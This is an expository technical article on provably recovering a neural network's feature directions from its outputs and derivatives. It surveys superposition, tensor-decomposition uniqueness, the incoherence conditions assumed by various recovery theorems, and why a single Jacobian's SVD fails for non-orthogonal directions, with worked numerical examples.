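# Provable recovery of feature directions in neural networks under incoherence assumptions

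## What it means to recover a network's feature directions

A neural network takes a list of numbers and computes an output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training sets the parameters through a very long run of small automatic adjustments, so someone can read every number in a trained network and still have no idea what it computes. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks compute. One of its more mathematical problems starts from the assumption that the output of a network, or of part of one, depends on the input only along certain unknown directions. The question is whether an algorithm can find those directions, and whether anyone can prove that it found the right ones.

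### A network as a sum of features

In the simplest case d numbers go in and one comes out. With x for the input, the model is

f(x) = σ_1(v_1 · x) + σ_2(v_2 · x) + … + σ_m(v_m · x)

Each feature direction v_i is a vector of length one. The inner product v_i · x measures how far the input x extends in that direction, and the response function σ_i turns that number into a contribution to the output. A common response function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Others include squares and exponentials. Mathematicians call each term a ridge function because it stays constant when x moves at right angles to v_i. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies, 2018) studies this sum as the general form of a shallow network, which has a single layer of response functions.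 *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) uses the same formula as the basic model of a network whose features an interpretability researcher wants to extract.

When the output is a vector, each feature also has an output direction u_i:

F(x) = σ_1(v_1 · x) u_1 + … + σ_m(v_m · x) u_m

Here v_i settles what the feature responds to, and u_i settles what it changes.

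A small example will do for most of what follows. Let the input be a pair (a, b), let both responses be squares, and let v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The directions are about 53 degrees apart and their inner product is 0.6. Then

f(a, b) = a² + (0.6a + 0.8b)²

The input (1, 0) produces 1 from the first feature and 0.36 from the second, for a total of 1.36. The input (−0.8, 0.6) is perpendicular to v_2, so only the first feature contributes, and the output is 0.64. With output directions u_1 = (1, 0) and u_2 = (0, 1), the two contributions appear in separate coordinates, so F(1, 0) = (1, 0.36), while the scalar function f gives only their sum. Recovering the directions means finding the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) by evaluating f or F.

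If a network has one hidden layer and its weights are known, each v_i is the incoming weights of a hidden unit, rescaled to length one. Recovering the v_i becomes a problem when we can only give the network inputs and observe its outputs. It is also a problem when ten layers of a large model together behave roughly like one shallow network, because the weights then don't contain the v_i. Deep causal transcoders, which are shallow networks that researchers fit to such a stretch of a language model, are an attempt to recover the v_i in this second case.

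### Why anyone wants the directions

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, often of several thousand numbers called activations, and updates that vector at each layer. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features, the properties of the text that the model uses, correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized this idea in interpretability. One of its examples is the older word-vector arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

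Researchers disagree about how much of a network fits this picture. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version looks false. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, and other models place numbers on a spiral when they add. Many examples support the weak version, but it is so loose that almost nothing could refute it.

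The evidence also depends on which feature the researcher thinks to test. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, researchers used a linear readout of activations to look for the board position in a model trained on records of Othello games. The readout distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers used the categories "my stone" and "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99 percent. Anyone who had tested only the colours would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. This is a good argument for methods that recover the directions from the function the network computes, without starting from a list of guesses.

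A network may have more features than dimensions, which complicates recovery. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more than d features by using directions that are not all orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, it kept all five. *Math for AI safety* (2026) draws the five directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31 and the other pairs about −0.81, so no two are orthogonal.

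Superposition causes interference, since a readout along one feature's direction also picks up neighbouring features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest possible case, in which two on-off features share one dimension with opposite signs. If one feature is on, a ReLU readout returns it exactly. If both are on, they cancel and the readout returns zero. This happens less often when features are rare, which is why sparsity makes superposition worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition also prevents a search from finding one feature, removing its direction and continuing in what remains, because removing the direction also removes parts of other features.

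The directions in these toy models are those along which a layer stores its features, whereas the v_i of the sum-of-features model are those along which later computation reads them. The two coincide in the toy network because the same matrix both stores and reads the features, but they may differ in a large model.

The goal is to "identify and enumerate over all features", which Elhage and colleagues hoped would let a developer make claims about everything a model might do, including things nobody had thought to test. They wanted to be able to claim that no feature for deception takes part in certain computations. They did not expect to find a model without any such feature, since a model that represents the world will represent deception too.

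Large laboratories have since set more modest goals for interpretability. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable benefits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, away from fully decomposing models and towards safety work that can matter within 6 to 18 months.

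Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons of InceptionV1, an early image model, and that ordinary flaws in architecture and tooling caused them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a sample of 500 neurons from the language model GPT-2 XL; in 2023 the figure for the whole model was 1.7 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. If Cammarata is right, the features of a single layer may be its own neurons, and the case for recovery algorithms would depend more on their use across many layers and on networks that can be accessed only through an interface.

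### Three goals that are easy to confuse

An algorithm might aim to predict f, to find the subspace that the v_i span, or to find each v_i. Success at predicting f can be mistaken for success at the other two.

Prediction means producing some function that agrees with f. The example shows how little this can say about directions. Multiplied out, f(a, b) is 1.36a² + 0.96ab + 0.64b², and so is

0.32(2a + b)² + 0.08(a − 2b)²

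This is also a sum of two squares along two unit directions, roughly (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), and it equals f at every input. But the first direction is 27 degrees from both true directions, and the second is 63 degrees from both, even if we allow its sign to be flipped. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that when a method learns directions by reconstructing activations, accurate reconstruction alone cannot identify the directions that generated the data.

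Finding the subspace is useful when a network has few features. If a network has a thousand inputs and two features, its output depends only on the input's projection onto the plane spanned by v_1 and v_2, so finding that plane reduces a thousand-dimensional problem to a two-dimensional one. Fornasier and colleagues begin by finding the subspace in this way. But any two independent vectors in the plane span it, so the plane does not determine v_1 and v_2. When the directions span the whole input space, as they usually do when m is at least d, knowing the subspace provides no information about them.

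Full recovery means finding every v_i, up to some unavoidable ambiguities. The order of the terms is arbitrary. So is the length of each v_i, because σ_i can absorb any rescaling, and the v_i are therefore given length one by convention. The sign of v_i is ambiguous when σ_i is even, like a square. It is also ambiguous when σ_i is unknown, since replacing v_i with −v_i and σ_i(t) with σ_i(−t) leaves the network unchanged. An algorithm that uses finitely many evaluations can only approximate the directions, so an estimate w counts as correct to within ε if the smaller of ‖w − v_i‖ and ‖w + v_i‖ is at most ε for some i. Full recovery also requires an estimate this close to every v_i.

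Some feature directions can't be recovered by any algorithm. If both responses in the example were the identity, f would be a + 0.6a + 0.8b = 1.6a + 0.8b, a single linear feature along (0.89, 0.45), and no evaluation of f could reveal that there had been two. Liu proves that this is the main obstacle in a broad setting, since features with sufficiently nonlinear responses are identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions. The ambiguous sum of squares doesn't contradict this result, because Liu assumes that each response has a bounded slope along the whole line, and the slope of a square grows without bound.

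### What the algorithm may look at

The weakest form of access is a set of samples, which are pairs of x and f(x) where x is drawn from some distribution. With query access, the algorithm can choose x. With derivative access, it also gets information about how the output changes as x moves slightly in each direction.

For samples alone, Liu points to lower bounds that grow exponentially in the smaller of d and m for statistical-query algorithms, a class that includes most standard learning methods. Queries avoid these bounds. They also yield approximate derivatives, since comparing f at a point with f at d nearby points gives its slope in every coordinate, which takes d + 1 evaluations. Samples can also replace derivatives if the density of the inputs is known. For instance, when x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average of f(x)(x xᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix, equals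 the average matrix of second derivatives. However, nobody has a formula for the density of a language model's activations.

An interpretability researcher who holds the model has the strongest access, because they can place any vector at any layer, run the rest of the network and compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, as in training. Liu gives this as a reason to study queries, since people who analyse a trained model already choose its inputs, and an algorithm that does so needs no assumption about where inputs come from. Researchers can still choose methods that use less access. Methods that learn from a stored collection of activations, for example, use only samples and no information about what the later layers do with them.

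### Derivatives as sums of simple pieces

Derivatives help because each feature depends on x through one number. The gradient of f, the vector of its first derivatives, follows from the chain rule:

∇f(x) = σ_1′(v_1 · x) v_1 + … + σ_m′(v_m · x) v_m

So every gradient is a mixture of feature directions, and gradients taken at enough random points will normally span the subspace. For a vector-valued network the first derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian:

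J(x) = σ_1′(v_1 · x) u_1 v_1ᵀ + … + σ_m′(v_m · x) u_m v_mᵀ

Each u_i v_iᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here v_i. Researchers already routinely use Jacobians on language models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over many positions in text to read out the concepts a model represents at a middle layer. They also built a version that groups similar activations and fits a Jacobian to each group, because some positions contribute very noisy gradients.

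Second derivatives of a scalar network form the Hessian matrix:

∇²f(x) = σ_1″(v_1 · x) v_1 v_1ᵀ + … + σ_m″(v_m · x) v_m v_mᵀ

Each rank-one term is now built from v_i alone. With squares σ_i″ is always 2, and the Hessian of the example is the same at every input:

2 v_1 v_1ᵀ + 2 v_2 v_2ᵀ, with rows (2.72, 0.96) and (0.96, 1.28)

The eigenvectors of this matrix are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), the wrong pair from before. They cannot be v_1 and v_2 because eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues are always orthogonal, and v_1 and v_2 are not. Fornasier and colleagues note that spectral decomposition of a single Hessian works in principle for orthogonal directions but leaves the non-orthogonal case unsolved.

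They solve this by using many Hessians. If the responses are not squares, the coefficients σ_i″(v_i · x) change with the input, and a collection of Hessians gives the whole family of matrices s v_1 v_1ᵀ + t v_2 v_2ᵀ. In the example, such a matrix has determinant 0.64st, so it has rank one only if s or t is zero. The only rank-one matrices in the family are therefore multiples of v_1 v_1ᵀ and v_2 v_2ᵀ, and an algorithm that searches the family for a low-rank matrix will find one of them.

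A vector-valued network offers another way out. Each output has its own Hessian, and stacking them gives a three-way array, the Hessian tensor:

T(x) = σ_1″(v_1 · x) u_1 ⊗ v_1 ⊗ v_1 + … + σ_m″(v_m · x) u_m ⊗ v_m ⊗ v_m

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the array is the product of one entry from each vector. In the example with u_1 = (1, 0) and u_2 = (0, 1), one layer of the stack is 2 v_1 v_1ᵀ and the other is 2 v_2 v_2ᵀ, so each feature has its own layer even when the activations are squares. A scalar f adds the layers together, which loses this separation. When the u_i do not line up with the output coordinates, every layer is a mixture of the features, but the proportions differ from layer to layer. Tensor decomposition algorithms use that difference to write T as a sum of rank-one terms, called factors, and read v_i and u_i off each factor. Each higher derivative adds one more copy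 of v_i to each term.

### Guarantees and heuristics

A recovery guarantee is a theorem that a particular algorithm returns the true directions, up to order, sign and a stated error, under stated conditions. Liu's result is a complete example. It assumes that every response has a slope of at most L, that the sine of the angle between any two directions is at least γ, and that the answers to queries contain only a small error. With high probability, each vector the algorithm returns is then close to some v_i or −v_i, and the algorithm finds every feature whose response differs from a straight line by more than the tolerance. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially in d, m, L, 1/γ and the other parameters. Most other guarantees require stronger conditions on the directions, usually some form of incoherence, which means that distinct directions have small inner products.

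A heuristic has no such theorem for the case at hand, and people use it because it seems to work. The best-known example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as combinations of a few directions at a time. Some of those directions are plainly meaningful to a human reader, but this is weaker evidence that the method works than it may seem. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect cases in which popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social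 emotion in a dead salmon.

A theorem guarantees recovery only for networks that satisfy its conditions, and someone has to check whether a given network does. It also doesn't guarantee that the recovered directions mean anything. A shallow network with random weights has feature directions too, and an algorithm that returned them would be fully correct, even though they would mean nothing to anyone.

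## The incoherence conditions and how strict they are

Most recovery guarantees rely on collecting derivatives into a matrix or tensor and splitting it into factors, one for each feature. Finding the smallest number of factors that add up to a given three-way tensor is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do it for every tensor. Håstad proved the NP-hardness for tensors of rational numbers, and Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, extended the result to real numbers. They also showed that finding the single factor closest to a given tensor is NP-hard. The third derivatives of a scalar network form a symmetric tensor, but counting the factors of a symmetric tensor is also NP-hard, as Hillar and Lim conjectured and *How hard is the tensor rank?* (2016) proved.

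These hardness results concern the worst case. *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) points out that they don't imply that a typical tensor is hard to decompose. A theorem can therefore guarantee that an algorithm recovers the feature directions if its assumptions exclude the hard cases. Incoherence conditions do this by limiting how similar the directions can be.

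Recovering feature directions would require some minimum angle between them even with unlimited computing time. Suppose two features have opposite responses, g and −g, and directions 0.001 radians apart. If the slope of g is at most 1, their contributions sum to at most 0.01 for inputs of length 10 or less. If the answers to queries contain errors of that size, no algorithm can tell this network from one that lacks both features. Liu notes that a minimum angle may not be necessary for approximating f, but is necessary for recovering the individual directions.

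### When a decomposition is unique

Every matrix of rank two or more has many decompositions into rank-one terms, which is why the Hessian in the earlier example also had a second, wrong pair of directions. Three-way tensors often have only one such decomposition. In 1977, Kruskal found a condition that guarantees this, and *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Rhodes, 2009) gives a proof.

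The condition uses the Kruskal rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest k such that every k of them are linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only that some k of them are. If a set contains two parallel vectors, for instance, its Kruskal rank is at most 1, however many other directions it covers. Now take a tensor that is a sum of m factors a_i ⊗ b_i ⊗ c_i, and write k_a, k_b and k_c for the Kruskal ranks of the three sets of vectors. Apart from reordering and rescaling, there is no other way to write the tensor with m factors if

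k_a + k_b + k_c ≥ 2m + 2

The factors of a Hessian tensor are u_i ⊗ v_i ⊗ v_i, so the condition becomes k_u + 2k_v ≥ 2m + 2. In the example with v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and two different output directions, every Kruskal rank is 2, so both sides equal 6 and the decomposition is unique. The scalar function f adds the two outputs, which amounts to giving both features the same output direction. Then k_u is 1, the left side drops to 5, and the condition fails.

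A Kruskal rank can't exceed the dimension, so with d dimensions on every side, the condition can hold only up to m = 3d/2 − 1 features, the limit *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) states. For d = 4,096, the length of the activation vectors in several language models, the limit is 6,143 features.

*Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) contains a new geometric proof of Kruskal's theorem. Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) relaxes the requirement on Kruskal ranks to one on ordinary ranks, and can establish uniqueness in cases where Kruskal's condition fails. Uniqueness extends much further if the directions are random. Wein reports that a symmetric three-way tensor with random factors has a unique decomposition when the number of factors is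 at most some constant times d².

A unique decomposition can still be hard to find. The fast algorithms that Wein describes for random three-way tensors work only up to around d^(3/2) factors, and Wein gives evidence that no fast algorithm can go further. Theorems about algorithms also need conditions that measure how close two directions are, which Kruskal's condition doesn't. Directions 0.001 radians apart are linearly independent, so a tensor can satisfy Kruskal's condition even though a tiny amount of noise would make its factors impossible to recover.

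### How close random directions are

As a baseline, two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude around 1/√d. This is because the squared inner products of any unit vector with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and by symmetry the squared inner product of two random unit vectors has the same average. For d = 4,096, the typical magnitude is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the vectors within about one degree of perpendicular.

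c_max, the largest absolute inner product between any two directions, is bigger because there are many pairs. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, show that among p random vectors it approaches 2√(log p / d), where log is the natural logarithm and log p is small compared with d. For 512 vectors in 4,096 dimensions this formula gives 0.078, and their more precise result puts the typical value at about 0.07. The maximum grows very slowly. With 262,144 vectors, 512 times as many, it is only about 0.10.

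### The conditions, from strictest to loosest

The theorems use six main kinds of condition, listed here roughly in order of how large an inner product they allow. Ranking them by how many features they allow would give a different order, because some conditions that allow large inner products allow relatively few features.

Exact orthogonality requires every inner product between different directions to be zero. This limits m to d, which rules out superposition. A linear transformation called whitening can make any linearly independent directions orthogonal. However, *Guaranteed Tensor Decomposition via Orthogonalized Alternating Least Squares* (Sharan and Valiant, 2017) points out that whitening is numerically unstable in high dimensions and is the step that takes the most computation in the methods that use it.

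The next kind of condition allows small inner products but requires c_max to shrink as the number of features grows. Sharan and Valiant's theorem for Orth-ALS, a decomposition algorithm that makes its estimates orthogonal before each update, requires c_max to be much smaller than 1/m² when all factors are equally strong. With ten features, every inner product must be well below 0.01. Random directions have a c_max of around 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so they meet the condition only if m is much smaller than d^(1/4). The theorem for the subspace power method in *Landscape analysis of an improved power method for tensor decomposition* (Kileel, Klock and Pereira, 2021) requires only m times c_max to be small. Random directions meet this condition for up to roughly √d features.

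These bounds depend on m because interference adds up. A theorem that only bounds c_max has to allow for the other m − 1 features all pushing a readout the same way. For 512 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the worst-case interference is 511 × 0.07, or about 36 times the signal. But the inner products of random directions are positive about as often as negative, so most of the interference cancels, and a typical total is √511/64, or about 0.35 times the signal.

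A proof can use this cancellation if it assumes that the directions are independent random draws from the unit sphere. Sharan and Valiant prove under this assumption that the tensor power method, which applies the tensor to a vector repeatedly until the vector converges to one factor, works as long as the number of features is much smaller than d. The algorithms that Wein describes handle up to about d^(3/2) features. But training doesn't draw directions at random. Features with related meanings may well be closer together, and the relevant evidence is inner products measured in a language model.

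Kileel and colleagues therefore separate out three properties of random directions that their proof for large m actually needs:

- The directions have the restricted isometry property, which means that any group of about d/log m of them, up to a constant, is nearly orthonormal. If a combination of directions from the group has coefficients a_1, a_2 and so on, its squared length is within a small percentage of a_1² + a_2² + ….
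- The square of c_max is at most a constant times log m / d, which is the rate in Cai and Jiang's result.
- The matrix whose entries are the inner products raised to some power n, (v_i · v_j)ⁿ, has an inverse whose size stays below a constant.

The powers allow m to exceed d. For example, three directions in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees are linearly dependent, since the middle one is the sum of the other two, so their matrix of inner products has no inverse. But the inner products between different directions are all 0.5 or −0.5, so their squares are all 0.25. The matrix with ones on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere does have an inverse, so the three matrices v_i v_iᵀ are linearly independent even though the v_i are not. Four such matrices can't be independent, because symmetric 2 × 2 matrices form a three-dimensional space. Symmetric d × d matrices form a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2,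 so m can be as large as roughly d²/2.

Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases*, use the same three conditions for networks and identify d²/2 as a ceiling for every method that relies only on second derivatives of a scalar network. They also give an example of how easily incoherence is lost. Most real units have a bias, a constant τ_i that the network adds to v_i · x before applying the response function. A standard trick removes biases by appending a 1 to every input and τ_i to every direction. Two perpendicular unit directions with biases of 0.5 then have an inner product of 0.2 after rescaling to unit length, more than ten times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Fornasier and colleagues therefore recover the biases in a separate step.

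Linear independence with a bounded condition number allows much smaller angles between features. The condition number is the ratio of the longest to the shortest vector that combinations of the v_i can produce when the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. In the two-feature example these lengths are √1.6 and √0.4, so the condition number is only 2 even though the inner product is 0.6. It is also about 2 for 512 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, whose c_max of 0.07 is far above the 1/m² (0.000004) in Sharan and Valiant's condition. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overparameterization*, assume a bounded condition number at every layer so that hidden directions cannot become nearly dependent. They also assume, among other things, that the features have sufficiently different spectral signatures, since the algorithm distinguishes them by eigenvalues, and they exclude squares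 as responses because the decomposition would usually not be unique. Linear independence limits m to at most d, so this condition excludes superposition, as orthogonality does.

The loosest condition is Liu's minimum angle, which requires the sine of the angle between any two directions to be at least γ. If γ is 0.1, directions can be as little as 6 degrees apart, with an inner product of 0.995. The condition doesn't separately limit the number of features. Random directions almost never violate it. By Cai and Jiang's formula for very large collections, it would take about 10^198 random directions in 4,096 dimensions before the closest pair was 6 degrees apart.

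| Condition | Features allowed | Scale at d = 4,096 | Result that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact orthogonality | up to d | 4,096 | Sharan and Valiant, special case of Orth-ALS |
| c_max much smaller than 1/m² | below d^(1/4) if directions are random | 8 | Sharan and Valiant, Orth-ALS |
| c_max much smaller than 1/m | below about d^(1/2) if directions are random | 64 | Kileel and colleagues, subspace power method |
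| Random directions | below d, or about d^(3/2), depending on the algorithm | 4,096 or 262,144 | Sharan and Valiant, tensor power method; algorithms described by Wein |
| Restricted isometry, small c_max and an invertible matrix of powered inner products | below d²/2 by a logarithmic factor | below 8.4 million | Fornasier and colleagues, 2025 |
| Linear independence with bounded condition number | up to d | 4,096 | Tang and colleagues |
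| Minimum angle | any number | no fixed limit | Liu |

### How to read these numbers

The figures for d = 4,096 only show scale. The Orth-ALS theorem guarantees recovery with high probability as d grows, provided that m grows more slowly than d^(1/4), but it doesn't give the constants, so it doesn't guarantee recovery of eight features in 4,096 dimensions.

Where the constants are available, they can make a condition much stricter than its scaling with d suggests. For tensors with three or four indices, the explicit bound in Kileel and colleagues' theorem holds if (m − 1) times c_max is at most 1/60. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical pair of random directions just meets this condition and three random directions usually fail it, although √d is 64. Logarithmic factors also lower the limit. Fornasier and colleagues require m log² m to be at most a constant times d². If that constant were 1, the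 limit at d = 4,096 would be about 122,000 features, far below 8.4 million and even below d^(3/2).

A network that fails a condition may still be easy to recover. When Kileel and colleagues ran the subspace power method on noiseless four-way tensors with 100 random factors in only 20 dimensions, it always converged to a true factor. Sharan and Valiant believe the d^(1/4) limit comes from their proof and that the algorithm itself can do better.

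Other limits come from the choice of method. A common way to find a factor of a four-way tensor is to search for the unit vector x that maximizes (v_1 · x)⁴ + (v_2 · x)⁴. If v_1 and v_2 are orthogonal, the maxima are exactly at the two directions, up to sign. As the angle between them shrinks, the maxima move away from the true directions, and Kileel and colleagues show that at 60 degrees or less they merge into a single maximum halfway between. The directions in the example are 53 degrees apart, so this search would return one vector that matches neither. The subspace power method maximizes a different function, which corrects for the inner products between the factors, and its maxima stay at v_1 and v_2.

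Some of these conditions are hard to check. If the directions are known, computing c_max, the condition number or the smallest angle is routine. But checking the restricted isometry property directly means examining every group of directions of a certain size, and there are more than 10^241 ways to choose 100 directions out of 10,000. Kileel and colleagues know that random directions satisfy their three conditions with high probability, but they don't know of any explicit construction that does so with so many more features than dimensions. When the algorithm has to find the directions, nobody can check any of these conditions in advance.

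### Strong and weak features

Incoherent directions are not enough for recovery if some features are much weaker than others. The strength of a factor is the number that multiplies it. In a Hessian tensor, the strength of feature i at the input x is σ_i″(v_i · x) times the length of u_i. It therefore depends on x, and it is zero wherever the feature's response is locally linear, which for a ReLU is everywhere except where v_i · x is zero.

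Sharan and Valiant's full condition is that c_max times the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest must be much smaller than 1/m². If the strongest feature is 100 times as strong as the weakest, the inner products have to be 100 times smaller than they would for equal strengths. The interference from a strong feature is proportional to its strength, so even a small inner product can let it drown out a weak one.

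Uneven strengths also make weak features harder to find. Sharan and Valiant show that the tensor power method, started from a random vector, converges to the factor with the largest product of strength and inner product with the starting vector. Those inner products behave like draws from a normal distribution. If one factor is c times weaker than the strongest half, its draw has to be c times as large as the largest of theirs. Because the tails of the distribution fall off quickly, finding that factor takes about m^(c²) random starts, up to a constant in the exponent. Making a feature half as strong roughly quadruples that exponent. Orth-ALS avoids most of these restarts by keeping later estimates away from factors it has already found.

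No choice of starting point helps once noise hides the weak feature. The subspace power method first estimates the space that the factors span, and Kileel and colleagues bound its error by e/(s − e), where e is the size of the noise and s is the smallest singular value of the tensor after it is rearranged into a matrix. A weak factor makes s small. If e is a tenth of s, the error is at most about 0.11. If e is half of s, the bound is 1, the largest possible error, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In Sharan and Valiant's experiments with noise and very uneven strengths, Orth-ALS did not recover every factor because the noise swamped the weakest.

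The theorems for networks impose similar requirements in different forms. Fornasier and colleagues give every unit the same response function and an output coefficient of 1, so strengths can differ only through the biases. They also assume that the Hessians vary enough across inputs to reveal every feature. Tang and colleagues require every hidden unit to have a minimum total influence on the next layer. Liu allows very weak features, but the guarantee doesn't cover features whose responses are within the error tolerance of a straight line.

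## Using first derivatives only: why the directions must be orthogonal

The simplest recovery method needs only the Jacobian J at a single input x, which is a sum of terms s_i u_i v_iᵀ, one for each feature. Here every u_i has length one, and the strength s_i is the slope of the feature's response at x times the original length of u_i. To split J into such terms, the method uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix in a similar form:

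J = t_1 p_1 q_1ᵀ + t_2 p_2 q_2ᵀ + …

The singular values t_k are nonnegative and ordered from largest to smallest. The left singular vectors p_k are orthonormal, as are the right singular vectors q_k. The method uses the q_k as estimates of the input directions and the p_k as estimates of the output directions.

### When the method works

Suppose that the v_i are orthogonal, the u_i are orthogonal, and the strengths are nonzero and differ in absolute value. When we multiply Jᵀ by J, every cross term contains some u_i · u_j, which is zero, so

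JᵀJ = s_1² v_1 v_1ᵀ + … + s_m² v_m v_mᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by v_i removes every term except one and leaves s_i² v_i, so v_i is an eigenvector with eigenvalue s_i². The right singular vectors are the unit eigenvectors of JᵀJ. Because the eigenvalues all differ, each has only one unit eigenvector up to sign, so every right singular vector with a nonzero singular value is v_i or −v_i for some i. The equation J v_i = s_i u_i then gives the matching output direction.

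If two strengths are equal, JᵀJ stretches every direction in the plane of those two features by the same amount, so the SVD can return any orthogonal pair in that plane. The method also misses any feature whose slope is zero at x, such as an inactive ReLU, and it can return at most d directions.

### Wedin's bound on noise

In practice we observe J + E, where E is an error. In a language model, E includes whatever a shallow network can't express. Wedin proved in 1972 that the singular vectors move only a little if E is small compared with the gaps between singular values. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give the bound in a convenient form. Let ‖E‖ be the largest length that E can give to a unit vector, and let Δ be the gap between the k-th and the next singular value of J. If Δ is larger than ‖E‖, the space spanned by the first k right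 singular vectors turns by an angle whose sine is at most

‖E‖ / (Δ − ‖E‖)

With an error of 0.1 and a gap of 1, the bound is 0.11, or about 6 degrees. With a gap of 0.2, the bound is 1, which rules out no angle. The bound holds even if the error isn't random, which is useful when the error comes from the structure of a real network. But it applies to the space that the first k vectors span. Determining a single vector requires a gap on both sides of its singular value.

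When the gaps between strengths are small, a small error can change the recovered directions substantially. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has the coordinate axes as its right singular vectors. Adding 0.01 to each of the two zeros rotates these vectors by almost 32 degrees. If 4,096 strengths lie between 0 and 1, the average gap is about 0.00024, so a tiny error could mix up most of the individual directions. The few largest strengths may still be far enough apart for their directions to remain stable.

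### A stable wrong answer

The earlier example had squares as responses, v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0.6, 0.8), u_1 = (1, 0) and u_2 = (0, 1). At the input (0.5, 0.25) both slopes are exactly 1, and the Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its right singular vectors are the normalized sum and difference of v_1 and v_2:

(v_1 + v_2) / ‖v_1 + v_2‖ = (0.89, 0.45)

(v_1 − v_2) / ‖v_1 − v_2‖ = (0.45, −0.89)

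The Hessian gave the same wrong pair. Even the better match, the sum, is 26.6 degrees from both true directions, although this example has no noise. The singular values are 1.26 and 0.63, so Wedin's bound guarantees that a small error would barely change the result. Stability under noise is therefore not evidence that the directions are right.

When the strengths are equal, making the directions more nearly orthogonal doesn't help. The singular vectors are still the sum and difference of the two directions, so the error is half the angle between v_1 and v_2. For an inner product of 1/64, which is typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest singular vector is 44.6 degrees off. If the strengths are 2 and 1, the SVD finds the stronger direction to within 0.3 degrees and the weaker to within 1.2. With those strengths and the original inner product of 0.6, the errors are 7 and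 44 degrees. Interference between features acts like noise, and the SVD is accurate only when that interference is small compared with the gaps between the strengths.

### Why a better algorithm wouldn't help

The Jacobian in the example has infinitely many decompositions that are as good as the true one. Take any two perpendicular unit vectors p and q in the output space. Since p pᵀ + q qᵀ is the identity matrix,

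J = p (Jᵀp)ᵀ + q (Jᵀq)ᵀ

Choosing p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1) gives the true input directions. Choosing p = (0.6, 0.8) and q = (−0.8, 0.6) gives (0.86, 0.51) and (−0.68, 0.74) after rescaling to length one. Rotating p and q by other angles gives other pairs, and for each pair there is a two-feature network with exactly this Jacobian. Because of this rotation ambiguity, an algorithm that receives only J must give the same answer for all of these networks, so it is wrong about nearly all of them, however long it runs. The SVD gives the decomposition in which the input directions are also orthogonal, which is correct if the true directions are orthogonal, but J alone does not determine whether they are.

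If the output directions don't have to be orthogonal either, J determines only the span of the active input directions.

Extra information can resolve the ambiguity. If the output directions are orthonormal and we already know u_1, then Jᵀu_1 = s_1 v_1 gives the first input direction. Jacobians at several inputs also help, because the slopes change from input to input while the directions stay fixed. But comparing Jacobians uses information about second derivatives. Averaging or stacking the Jacobians and then taking one SVD doesn't help, because the SVD again returns orthogonal vectors.

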